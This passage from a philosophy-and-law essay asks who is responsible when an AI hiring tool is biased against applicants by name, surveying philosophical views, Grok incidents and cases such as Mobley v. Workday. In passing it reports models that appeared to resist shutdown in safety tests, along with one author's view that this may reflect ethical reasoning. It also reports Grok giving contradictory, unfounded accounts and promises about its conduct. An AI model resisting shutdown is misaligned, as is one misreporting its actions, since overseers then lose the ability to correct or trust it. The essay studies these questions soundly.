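In another study, by Gordon Moskowitz and Peizhong Li, people who thought about a time they had succeeded in treating others fairly became worse at inhibiting stereotypes. A recruiter who is complacent about her fairness may therefore be more biased than one who worries about it.

Holroyd also compares two people who blink more and make less eye contact when they talk to a Black person. One has openly racist beliefs and is trying to be polite. The other believes in fairness, mainly because prejudice causes trouble, and is confident that she is always fair. Neither can control her blinking. Holroyd thinks we would hold the first person responsible for her blinking because it results from her beliefs. She argues that we should hold the second responsible too, because her half-hearted commitment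 to fairness lets the bias affect her behavior.

Holroyd also rejects the claim that responsibility requires direct control. Nobody can play the piano well just by deciding to, but people can learn by practising. Similarly, the recruiter could seek out capable B-named colleagues, or plan in advance what to do when she sees an unfamiliar name.

In one study of the race IAT, 64% of participants noticed that their responses fell short of their standards, though only 37% of those attributed this to negative attitudes. Holroyd's main point, however, is that if responsibility required people to be aware of everything that influences them, far too much would be excused, since unnoticed influences affect even careful decisions. Automatic behaviour can also respond to reasons, as when a good tennis player adjusts her shot to the situation without deliberating.

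Holroyd concludes only that the usual excuses don't always work. Her evidence also leaves open whether a stronger commitment to fairness reduces bias, because people with weaker biases may find it easier to care about fairness.

Levy defends a stricter condition in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014). He argues that a person is responsible for an act only if she is conscious of the facts that give it its moral significance. For the recruiter, the important fact is that the name lowered the rating she gave. Levy uses "conscious" in the access sense, meaning that the information is available for her to use in reasoning. Only then can she check it against everything else she believes and values. Without that check, he thinks, the act doesn't express her values as a whole and she doesn't properly control it. On this view, the recruiter isn't directly responsible for the individual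 rejections, though she might be responsible for refusing to look at her record.

Levy's condition doesn't automatically exclude language models, because it doesn't require felt experience. But to meet it, the hiring tool would need information about the name's influence when it decides, and the evidence on unverbalised bias suggests that models often lack this information or don't use it. The tool would then have the same excuse as the recruiter. It would lose that excuse if it acknowledged in its trace that the name was lowering the applicant's rating but still rejected them.

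If Holroyd is right, the tool's lack of awareness doesn't by itself excuse it. But her case for blaming people relies on what they care about and what they could have done over weeks or months. The tool can't practise between runs or seek out counterexamples. Someone at the firm decides whether to leave reasoning switched on and whether to save a note about unfamiliar names. People therefore have most of the long-range control over the bias. An agent that could write and revise its own notes would have more of that control than this tool does.

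### Keshet's argument against responsible models

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that no current language model is an appropriate subject of moral responsibility. His argument covers all systems that generate output by repeatedly sampling the next token, including reasoning models and models that process images or sound. He calls them transformer-based systems, after the network design most of them use.

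1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. Making such a commitment takes both intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action.
3. An agent that can do this has free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have no intrinsic intentionality and can't perform self-attributed actions, so they don't have this kind of free will.
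5. It is therefore a mistake to hold transformer-based systems morally responsible.

Keshet supports the first premise by comparing a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver has committed herself to a course of action and can be asked to defend it.

Intentionality, in the second premise, means being about something. When someone thinks "there is a dog in the yard", the thought is about the dog and means something to her. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer reading of 22°C seems to be about something only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned. Keshet calls the thought's intentionality intrinsic and the reading's derived. He argues that commitment requires the intrinsic kind, because a person who makes a promise must understand it as something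 she herself has to do. Self-attributed action means taking an act as one's own, so that one can stand by it or repudiate it.

The third premise is that free will is distinct from randomness. An agent acts freely if she acts for reasons, controls what she does and regards it as her own, whether or not anyone could have predicted the act.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Keshet argues that training a model to predict tokens gives it the statistical patterns of language without any grasp of meaning. A model trained only on text learns only how words relate to other words. He says models that also receive images still rely mainly on their text patterns and often describe things that aren't in the images. When the program samples one token rather than another, nobody has weighed the alternatives. The same applies when a reasoning model writes several solutions and the program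 selects the most common, because the model doesn't endorse any of them.

He considers four objections:

- **The intentional stance.** Dennett's followers might say that a system counts as an agent if we can usefully predict it by attributing beliefs and desires. Keshet replies that this tells us how we model the system, and doesn't make the beliefs meaningful to it.
- **Functionalism.** Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, so the right organisation would be enough. He answers that two systems can match in input and output without the second one's states meaning anything to it.
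- **Compatibilism.** Compatibilists think that a fully determined act can be free if it has the right kind of cause, such as a mechanism that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this, but claims that models follow statistical correlations and don't recognise reasons.
- **Moral reasoning in outputs.** Models can write sophisticated moral arguments. But a model may say that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

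### Testing the premises

Keshet is right about sampling, because setting the temperature to zero would remove the randomness from the hiring tool's answers without making the tool any more or less responsible. But the better arguments that machines can be responsible don't rely on randomness, so this doesn't count against them.

Keshet's case against intrinsic intentionality is less secure. As Millière and Buckner point out, the fact that a model was trained to predict doesn't show that prediction is all it does, and the Othello model developed a representation of the board from lists of moves. Keshet's claim that training doesn't use sampling is true of the first stage, but developers now often add reinforcement learning. In that stage a model generates answers and is rewarded for the better ones, so its own mistakes affect the final model.

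Goldstein and Levinstein would add that selection during training can give an internal state a standard of correctness. If so, the state can be mistaken, unlike Keshet's thermometer. Keshet would probably reply that the state still means nothing to the model. But he allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, and he gives no test for which physical systems have it. His description of how models are designed therefore does little to settle whether they have it.

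The reply to functionalism has a similar gap. It shows that matching inputs and outputs aren't enough, but this doesn't refute functionalists, who care about how a system is organised inside. The reply to compatibilism wrongly assumes that a statistical system can't respond to reasons. A person responds to reasons even though we can describe their brain as a network of firing cells, so calling a model statistical doesn't settle whether it responds to reasons. The auditor's three added sentences would be better evidence.

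On self-attributed action, Keshet says that a model's computation involves no self-reference. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) describes research that makes this doubtful. Models trained to behave in a particular way could describe that behaviour when asked, and some models could partly recognise text they had written. But a system can recognise an act without owning it, just as a person may recognise her handwriting in an old diary and disown everything she wrote. If the hiring tool owned a decision, we would expect it to defend or correct the decision, and to decide similar cases accordingly. A tool that admits its unfairness and repeats it in the next run has neither defended its decision nor made a lasting correction.

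Fenoglio argues that making a commitment means holding a position in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and stop taking your word. He doesn't think better evidence of self-knowledge would help, because no experiment on an isolated system could show that it holds such a position. He leaves open whether future institutions could give one to an AI system. His account fits the fact that responsibility is partly social, but capacities must matter too. We give children more responsibility as they become able to handle it, and a thermostat wouldn't become answerable for the temperature if we gave it a place in our institutions.

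Keshet's argument is therefore most convincing about commitment. It gives us good reason to doubt that present models are answerable for what they produce. It gives weaker support for the claims that no model responds to reasons and that nothing a model does could express a character of its own.

### The case for artificial moral agents

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argue that a system can be a moral agent without having a mind. They count a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside trigger, and can adapt the rules by which it changes. Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can do moral good or harm.

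Whether something meets these conditions depends on which of its features we choose to observe. Floridi and Sanders call this the level of abstraction. The hiring tool doesn't adapt in use if we look only at its parameters, but it may if we look at the whole product, including notes that it writes and later follows.

Floridi and Sanders conclude that such a system can be accountable, by which they mean only that it is the source of the harm and that we may correct or remove it. They don't claim that it is responsible in the way a person with intentions is. This makes their view easier to accept than it first appears. Keshet, for example, could agree that the hiring tool is a source of unfair decisions and that someone should correct it.

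Christian List makes a stronger claim in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by comparing AI systems with companies and other organised groups. Suppose a panel of three must interview every applicant who is both qualified and reliable, and no others. Ann thinks one applicant is both, Ben thinks the applicant is qualified but unreliable, and Cara thinks the applicant is reliable but unqualified. If the panel votes on each question separately, it finds the applicant qualified and reliable, each by two votes to one, so it must interview her. Yet Ben and Cara would each have turned her down, so the decision belongs to the panel in a way that it doesn't belong to most of its members.

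We already hold companies responsible, though few people think they have feelings. List argues that a group can be responsible if it can make moral judgments about its options and act on them, has the information it needs, and controls what it does. He thinks an AI system could meet the same conditions in principle. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that only conscious beings can be responsible. But a company consists of people who understand criticism and can change its policies, and it has money to compensate those it harms. A hiring tool has no such people or money, so the fact that we blame companies doesn't show that we could usefully blame the tool.

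Williams (2022), in *Can Machines Be Morally Responsible?*, uses implicit bias to argue that recognising reasons need not be conscious. An unconscious judgment that members of some group are less hard-working may affect a recruiter's decisions. If we hold her responsible for that, we can't insist that a machine must be conscious to recognise reasons. The argument works only for those who already blame the recruiter, which Levy would not do in the ordinary case. The example is also awkward, because the recruiter fails to recognise that group membership is irrelevant. Holroyd's tennis player is a better example of someone who responds to good reasons without thinking about them.

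Williams claims that a future system could meet every condition for responsibility, as far as we could practically tell. We would then have no reason to treat it differently just because it was artificial. Williams doesn't claim that present systems are responsible.

Newer defences point to existing systems. Frank Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that some agents built on language models have free will in a functional sense, because they have goals, face real alternatives and control which one they take. One example is Voyager, which plays the computer game Minecraft. Martela treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, and a game-playing agent may never have to consider a moral reason.

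Joseph Boland's *Moral Responsibility or Obedience* (2025), which Keshet mentions as an example of the trend he opposes, discusses safety tests in which models appeared to disobey shutdown instructions. Boland suggests that this behaviour may be early evidence of ethical reasoning. But a model that was just continuing its original task might do the same. To tell the two apart, researchers could vary whether the task was worth completing. If a model resisted shutdown equally when helping a patient and when sorting a list of colours, it would not seem to be acting on a moral reason.

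### Could a belief itself wrong someone?

The harm discussed so far has been lost interviews, but Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, suggest that an AI system's belief about a person could wrong her even if nobody acted on it. They extend an idea that the philosophers Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder call doxastic wronging. Basu and Schroeder argue that we owe someone an apology only if we have wronged her. If a man assumes that a Black guest at a party is a waiter, he seems to owe the guest an apology even if he never says anything.

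Ma and Valton's example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, and a 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man who had committed two armed robberies and attempted a third. If a judge gave Borden a longer sentence because of the score, that would clearly wrong her. One of the co-authors finds it very intuitive that the score would have wronged her even if nobody had seen or used it, but the other doesn't.

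The idea that beliefs can wrong people could matter for the CVs if post-training had equalised the tool's recommendations but not its estimates of the applicants. Nobody would lose an interview because of a name, but if the idea is right, B-named applicants would still have a complaint. If it's wrong, the low estimates would matter only because another part of the software might one day use them.

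Even if Borden was wronged, that doesn't make COMPAS the wrongdoer. Ma and Valton think that, for now, the designers or deployers will generally be responsible. They add that future systems might be more responsible for their beliefs than people are. People can't simply choose what to believe, and with limited time and memory they have to rely on generalisations. A machine that processed more information and could delete its own records would have less of an excuse. But lacking an excuse is not enough to make something responsible. For example, nobody blames a pocket calculator when the total on a bill is wrong, even though it has no trouble with arithmetic.

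### Grok's apology and non-apology

Around New Year 2026, several news organisations reported that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had apologised for generating a sexualised image of two young girls and posting it on X. Grok had generated the image at a user's request, and it produced the apology after a user told it to write "a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". The reply expressed deep regret, attributed the incident to a failure in safeguards and stated that xAI was reviewing the matter. When asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok dismissed the image as "just pixels" and suggested that critics log off. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* prints both statements and criticises reporters for treating the first as an admission by the company.

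The two statements alone are weak evidence about answerability. A ghostwriter could write both on request and still have a view of her own. But we could ask her which one she believed and hold her to the answer. Grok's answers varied even when the questions were plainer. According to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*, Grok told one user on the Thursday that there had been isolated cases of such images, and told another on the Friday that it didn't generate any.

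The word "I" in the apology is also misleading, because the run that wrote the apology was almost certainly not the run that produced the image. Its only information about the image may have come from the posts in its context, and nothing in the apology suggests that it had any information about why the safeguards failed. An answerable agent has to be able to give its reasons for what it did, but Grok produced a plausible explanation of what had happened in another run.

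Grok also made promises that it couldn't keep. Futurism's *Elon Musk After His Grok AI Did Disgusting Things to Literal Children* quotes a reply in which Grok said that "we" were urgently fixing the safeguards. But Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) found no official acknowledgement of the problem from xAI, X or Musk. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM* (2026) reported that when X's safety team did respond, it blamed users and didn't apologise for how Grok worked. Meanwhile, Grok published at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or partly undressed in under five minutes, according to a *Wired* count quoted by Techdirt. Grok did not take responsibility by apologising, because it carried on as before, and the same would be true of a person who did that.

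A system that always gave the same account of a decision would be better in one respect, because others could check the account and argue with it. But a recorded message never changes either, so consistency isn't enough to show that a system is responsible. Suppose the hiring tool always gave thin experience as the reason for rejecting an applicant. If it would have recommended her with an A name, that account would be consistent but false. Developers could also train a model never to write a defiant statement, which would make its apologies more uniform but not more sincere.

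To treat the tool as answerable, we would want its account of a decision to match what changed the decision. The account should stay the same however users ask for it, but change when someone produces good evidence against it. It should also affect what the tool does next. We can test for each of these, and a system that passed every test would be very different from Grok in January 2026. Keshet would probably still deny that the account meant anything to the system, but we would have much more reason to ask the system for one.

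### What blaming or sanctioning a model could consist of

Blaming a person usually means resenting what she did and expecting her to feel guilty about it. If a recruiter tells the hiring tool that a decision was unfair, this may change the tool's later decisions in the same run. The tool may also write that it feels terrible, but this is poor evidence that it feels guilty, because a user can get such a sentence just by asking for it.

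Sanctions can serve to prevent future mistakes and need not depend on guilt. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs*, argues that a model can count as responsible only if it could in principle learn from its mistakes, so that people could train it by sanctioning its errors. He compares this with blaming a flatmate for eating someone else's leftovers, where the blame is partly meant to stop the flatmate doing it again. But he accepts the common objection that a machine can't suffer and so can't experience anything as a punishment. He concludes that today's systems are not yet the kind of agents that can be held responsible.

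Whether retraining counts as a sanction depends on what sanctions are for. If they are only meant to prevent more harm, retraining can do that very well, but so can replacing a car's brakes, which nobody thinks punishes the car. A sanction on a person normally also gives her a reason to behave differently, which she can understand and accept or resent. Retraining can change a model without giving it any such reason, just as training on insecure code made GPT-4o hostile to humans without giving it any evidence against them. Retraining also cannot affect the instance that made the unfair decision, because that instance has already ended.

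A threat is closer to an ordinary sanction because it gives the system a reason in advance. The auditor could tell the tool that the firm will withdraw it if it treats applicants unequally, then repeat the paired test. For comparison, she would need to run the test again with an instruction that asks for equal treatment but doesn't mention withdrawal. If both reduced the gap equally, the threat would have added nothing. If the threat reduced it more, the tool would be responding to the prospect of a sanction, though that still wouldn't show that it minded being withdrawn.

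Floridi and Sanders propose modifying a harmful system, disconnecting it or deleting it. Withdrawing the hiring tool would protect future applicants and might serve as a public acknowledgement that the firm had treated people unfairly. That acknowledgement would be for the applicants and the developer. The tool doesn't have to understand the withdrawal for it to work, so calling it a punishment adds little.

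Accountability also includes repairing harm, which is the part present systems are least able to do. A reply to *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a post on an online forum, says that language models can't make amends or pay penalties, and that nobody can rely on their testimony. Some of this could change. Williams suggests attaching a compensation fund to an AI system, and a firm could let an agent control one, but the money would have to come from the system's creators or users. If the hiring tool has turned down real applicants because of their names, someone at the firm will have to reopen their applications.

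## How to assign responsibility among developers, deployers and users

The person who reopens those applications may have done nothing wrong. The developer never wrote a rule about names. The firm bought a product that other firms also use. The recruiter saw one recommendation at a time and had no reason to doubt any of them. If all three have good excuses, perhaps nobody is to blame for the interviews that B-named applicants lost.

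### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias called this kind of situation a responsibility gap in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We hold the maker or operator of an ordinary machine responsible because they can predict what it will do. Matthias argued that nobody can predict what a machine that learns its own behaviour will do, so society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He thought that if such a weapon committed a war crime, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander and pointless to blame the machine. He concluded that using these weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

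For the hiring tool, the argument runs as follows:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. Nobody could have foreseen or controlled what the tool would do with a particular CV.
3. The tool itself is not a suitable target of blame.
4. Therefore, nobody is to blame when the tool rejects an applicant because of her name.

The weak point is the step from the second premise to the conclusion. The firm couldn't have known that one particular applicant would lose an interview, but it could have known that a hiring model might treat applicants differently because of their names, since researchers had published audits showing this. A restaurant that never cleans its kitchen can't predict which customer will fall ill, but we still blame it when one does. The tool's fixed parameters also make it easier to test than the machines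 that worried Matthias, because it doesn't change between testing and use.

The argument works better for a bias that nobody thought to look for. Some unverbalised biases in earlier experiments, such as a preference for formal writing in loan applications, are less obvious than racial or gender bias. A careful firm might miss one of these and have a reasonable excuse, at least until someone discovers the bias.

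### Does the gap matter?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that the gap exists. He argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that takes several forms and can adapt to new technology. This reply is useful because the argument above concerns only blame. Even if the firm deserved no blame for a bias it couldn't have found, applicants could still ask it to explain and correct its decisions.

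Peter Königs is less sure that there are no responsibility gaps, but in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022) he challenges those who worry about them to explain when they occur and why they are bad. One worry is that a firm that can't be blamed may take less care. That is a good reason to make the firm pay for the harm, which doesn't require finding a guilty person. Sparrow's worry about just war has no obvious equivalent in recruitment.

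Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant argue in *Find the Gap* (2024) that knowledge and control are a distraction, because people often lack both over their own behaviour. The human recruiter, for example, may not know why she rejected a B-named applicant. They favour accounts on which we hold people responsible partly to make them better agents. They see the real gap as one of vulnerability. A rejection can hurt an applicant, and the applicant's reproach can hurt a human recruiter, but nothing in the exchange can hurt the tool. Compensation from the firm would not remove that imbalance, but requiring a recruiter to meet rejected applicants and explain the decisions might reduce it.

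Organisations also face the older "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Mihaela Constantinescu and Muel Kaptein (2025) argue in *Responsibility Gaps, LLMs & Organisations* that language models make this problem worse. They propose looking at many agents, at several levels, and at how they interact. In the CV case, a manager may have chosen the product, a second employee may have written its instructions, and a third may have cut the time that recruiters had to check its recommendations. Each decision may have been reasonable on its own, but whoever was in charge of all three people should have noticed that nobody was checking the results.

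The gap is therefore real for some harms but narrower than Matthias suggested, and it concerns blame much more than explanation or repair.

### Tracing the bias to its source

To divide responsibility for the six-point gap, an investigator should first find out what produced it. The table lists four possible sources.

| Source | Evidence for it | Who could have known and changed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
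| Training text | The gap exists before post-training | The developer |
| Post-training | The gap appears or grows after post-training | The developer |
| Instructions and supplied documents | The gap shrinks with neutral instructions | Whoever wrote or approved them, usually the firm |
| Choice of use | The gap shrinks when a recruiter rereads the CVs, or when the tool reasons before it answers | The firm |

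The auditor can usually test the last two herself. To distinguish the first two, she needs the model from before post-training, which many developers keep private. If a developer withholds that evidence, others can reasonably hold it responsible for both.

Several sources may also combine. Suppose the auditor repeats her paired test with a second model and with neutral instructions that don't mention "fitting in". These are the gaps in favour of A-named applicants, in percentage points. Apart from the original six, the figures are invented.

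| | Firm's instructions | Neutral instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present model | 6 | 2 |
| Second model | 1 | 0 |

Changing the instructions would remove four points of the gap, and changing the model would remove five. These add up to nine, more than the whole gap, because part of the gap arises only when this model receives these instructions. Either the developer or the firm could have prevented most of the harm, so neither is excused because the other could have prevented it too. Responsibility therefore shouldn't be divided in proportion to these figures, with five-ninths assigned to the developer and the rest to the firm.

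Next, the investigator should ask who could have known about the bias. The developer could have tested the model with CVs in general but had probably never seen the firm's instructions. The firm could have run the auditor's test before it used the tool on anyone. The recruiter never saw matching CVs, so she had much less chance of noticing the bias. She would be more to blame if she had ignored complaints or approved every recommendation without reading the CV.

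What people know also changes over time. Once the auditor reports her results, the firm can no longer plead ignorance. If it screens 10,000 B-named applicants a year, a six-point gap means they get about 600 fewer interviews, or 50 fewer for every month the firm delays.

Finally, the investigator should ask who benefits and who can repair the harm. The firm saves its recruiters' time and the developer earns a fee, while the recruiter gains little. It therefore seems fair that the firm and the developer should bear the cost of mistakes, even those they couldn't have foreseen. Only the firm can reopen the old applications, because it holds them.

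The firm won't know which rejections to reopen, though. In the test, the tool rejected 540 B-named CVs, and 90 of these (one in six) had a matching A-named CV that got an interview. It also rejected 480 A-named CVs, and 30 of these (one in 16) had a matching B-named CV that got an interview. Some of these differences may be chance. If real applications follow the same pattern, most rejected B-named applicants would have been rejected anyway, but nobody can identify the others from the rejections alone. The firm should have someone review all the rejected applications with the names removed, starting with the B-named ones if it can't review them all at once.

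On these facts, the firm has the main duty to explain what happened and put it right. The developer shares the blame because it sold a model for screening applicants and either did not find out or did not disclose how the model responded to names.

### Grok's posts of July 2025

The Grok case shows that responsibility for a bias depends heavily on whether it comes from instructions or training. In July 2025, the chatbot posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed an outdated instruction accidentally included in the system prompt, the text that the company places before every conversation. The instruction told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements and not to follow mainstream opinion blindly. xAI said this had led Grok to copy the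 tone of the posts it was replying to, even extremist ones, and that the underlying model was not at fault. xAI took Grok offline temporarily and removed the instruction.

The Decoder called this a flimsy excuse. Musk had said he wanted to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts", and reasoning traces from Grok 4 showed it searching for Musk's own posts on topics like abortion and immigration. xAI said it would correct this behavior in the model itself. xAI's revised prompt still instructed Grok to make politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

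Both explanations could be partly right. An instruction to be politically incorrect doesn't mention Hitler, so the references to him must have come from the model's training. But if the posts stopped when xAI removed the instruction, the instruction was probably necessary too. xAI could have tested this by giving the same instruction to other models, as in the auditor's comparison above. Outsiders could check only what xAI said about its prompts, because it had published those but very little about its training.

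Different people are responsible for a bias depending on whether it came from an instruction or from training. Someone wrote the instruction, someone else may have approved it, and the company's records should show who did so and when. Anyone with access can remove an instruction within minutes. A bias learned in training results from the choices of those who selected the data and the post-training, and it may affect every product built on the model. xAI was both developer and deployer, so blaming the prompt moved responsibility from one part of the company to another. If a hiring firm had written the same kind of instruction for another company's model, blaming the prompt would have moved much of the responsibility to the firm.

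An earlier incident shows the limits of blaming one person. In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The company reversed it once users complained. The employee was responsible for the wording, but xAI was responsible for letting one person change the prompt without a review, and another faulty instruction reached Grok five months later.

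A chatbot's political instructions can also do harm that is harder to trace than an offensive post. Monti (2026) argues in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* that chatbots influence how people form opinions but cannot take part in the discussion as equals. He warns that whoever decides which values a widely used chatbot expresses could gain a form of domination over public debate. If he is right, the people who write a chatbot's political instructions owe the public an explanation even when no single answer is scandalous.

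### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. In disparate treatment, an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race. In disparate impact, a practice that may look neutral disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent. The employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business.

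Suppose the A and B names indicate race. If the firm chose the tool because it favoured A-named applicants, that would be disparate treatment. If the firm knew nothing about the gap, a B-named applicant would probably have to rely on a disparate impact claim. The firm would struggle to defend the gap, because a name has no bearing on how well someone does a job.

The applicant might still have trouble showing that the gap is large enough. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a group's selection rate as a sign of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is 46/52, or about 88%, so the tool would pass. Smaller differences can also count under the guidelines if they are significant both statistically and in practice, and the auditor's result was very unlikely to be due to chance. Her test is excellent evidence that names affect the tool's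 decisions, but it used fictitious applicants, so the applicant would also need evidence of how real B-named applicants fared.

### Mobley v. Workday: the vendor as agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was turned down for every one. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In February 2023, he sued Workday but none of the employers.

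Workday argued that, as a software vendor, it was not covered by the discrimination laws. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, as do the federal laws on age and disability. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to Workday the traditional task of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. Lin saw no basis in the statutes for treating delegation to software differently from delegation to a person.

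She contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet. An employer could use a spreadsheet to reject every applicant over 40, but the company that made it would not be the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

Lin also described a legal version of the responsibility gap. Suppose a vendor knows that its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, but the employers using it don't know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination. It seemed to Lin that nobody would be liable if the vendor couldn't be liable as an agent.

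Lin's order of 12 July 2024 allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, but knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. Lin did not have to consider what the software believed or intended. She was deciding only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a claim, and she did not find that Workday's tools discriminate. The company denies that they do. In a statement quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, it said its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control.

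That reply creates a difficulty for both sides, because an agent normally acts under someone else's control, and employers can't inspect how Workday's tools reach their results. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, answers that a right of control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. An employer can end the contract, turn off features, audit the results and overrule individual decisions. This reading of the law is plausible, but it prevents the employer from avoiding responsibility by claiming that it had no control over the tool.

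The order does not settle how the law would treat our hiring tool's developer. If the developer sells a finished screening product, the developer looks much like Workday. If the firm rents a general-purpose language model and writes its own screening instructions, the developer may never have agreed to perform a hiring function, but the model, unlike a spreadsheet, still helps decide who gets an interview.

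In May 2025, Lin let the age claim go forward provisionally as a collective action that other applicants could join. Chang reports that Workday processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. On 22 June 2026, Lin also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she held that an agent is directly liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. In July, according to Law360's page on *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law.

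The applicants asked for class status in September 2026 (Hoff, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*, 2026). On 10 November, Workday urged the court not to let them proceed as a group, arguing that they couldn't show that the tools had been used against all of them in the same way (Hoff, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*, 2026). This dispute resembles the auditor's question about sources. A bias in the shared model would affect applicants to many employers, whereas a bias in one employer's settings would affect only that employer's applicants.

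Federal agencies have pulled back from disparate impact cases since President Trump ordered them in April 2025 to give such cases low priority. The order didn't repeal the disparate impact rule, which Chang notes is written into Title VII, so applicants can still sue, but they are less likely to have the government's help.

### Chatbots, autonomy and defective products

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It wrongly told him that he could claim the reduction after his trip. When he sued, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. A British Columbia tribunal ruled against the airline on 14 February 2024 in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. The tribunal member said this argument amounted to treating the chatbot as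 "a separate legal entity", when it was simply part of the airline's website, and called that "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024).

The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. According to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*, this requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reliance on it and a resulting loss. The airline was careless because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Its liability didn't depend on whether the chatbot believed the answer it gave. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, according to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*.

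California has since written a similar principle into law. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, they may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation and whether the harm was foreseeable. According to the summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws, they can also argue that someone else was at fault.

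The statute therefore addresses only part of Matthias's argument. The hiring firm couldn't argue that the tool, rather than the firm, caused the harm, but in a negligence case it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the bias. It could also blame the developer, and the developer could blame the firm's instructions. AB 316 doesn't create a new right to sue or mention a system's intentions. Whether anyone's intent matters depends on the claim the injured person brings.

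The European Union has gone further for some harms. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Compensation without blame is a direct way to fill a responsibility gap. However, the directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not discrimination alone, so a B-named applicant who lost an interview would have to rely on equality law.

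The EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm. It classes systems that filter job applications as high-risk. Their developers must examine training data for biases and design the systems so that people can oversee them, and deployers must assign competent people to do so. An amending law has postponed these duties for recruitment systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

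None of these laws requires a court to decide what the AI system believes or intends.

| Law or claim | What matters | Whose intent matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disparate treatment | Worse treatment because of a protected characteristic | The employer's or its agent's |
| Disparate impact | A practice that causes a disproportionate effect and has no business justification | Nobody's |
| Negligent misrepresentation, as in *Moffatt* | A careless false statement that causes a loss | Nobody's |
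| California's AB 316 | The defendant can't blame the AI's autonomy | Depends on the underlying claim |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect that causes certain kinds of damage | Nobody's |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Whether developers and deployers took the required precautions | Nobody's |

### Do people blame a firm less when an algorithm discriminates?

Motives may matter more to the public than they do under these laws. Bigman, Wilson, Arnestad and colleagues (2022) tested this in eight studies, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*. They asked people about companies whose hiring discriminated against women, and varied whether an algorithm or a person made the decisions. The participants included online volunteers, a roughly representative sample and people who worked in technology.

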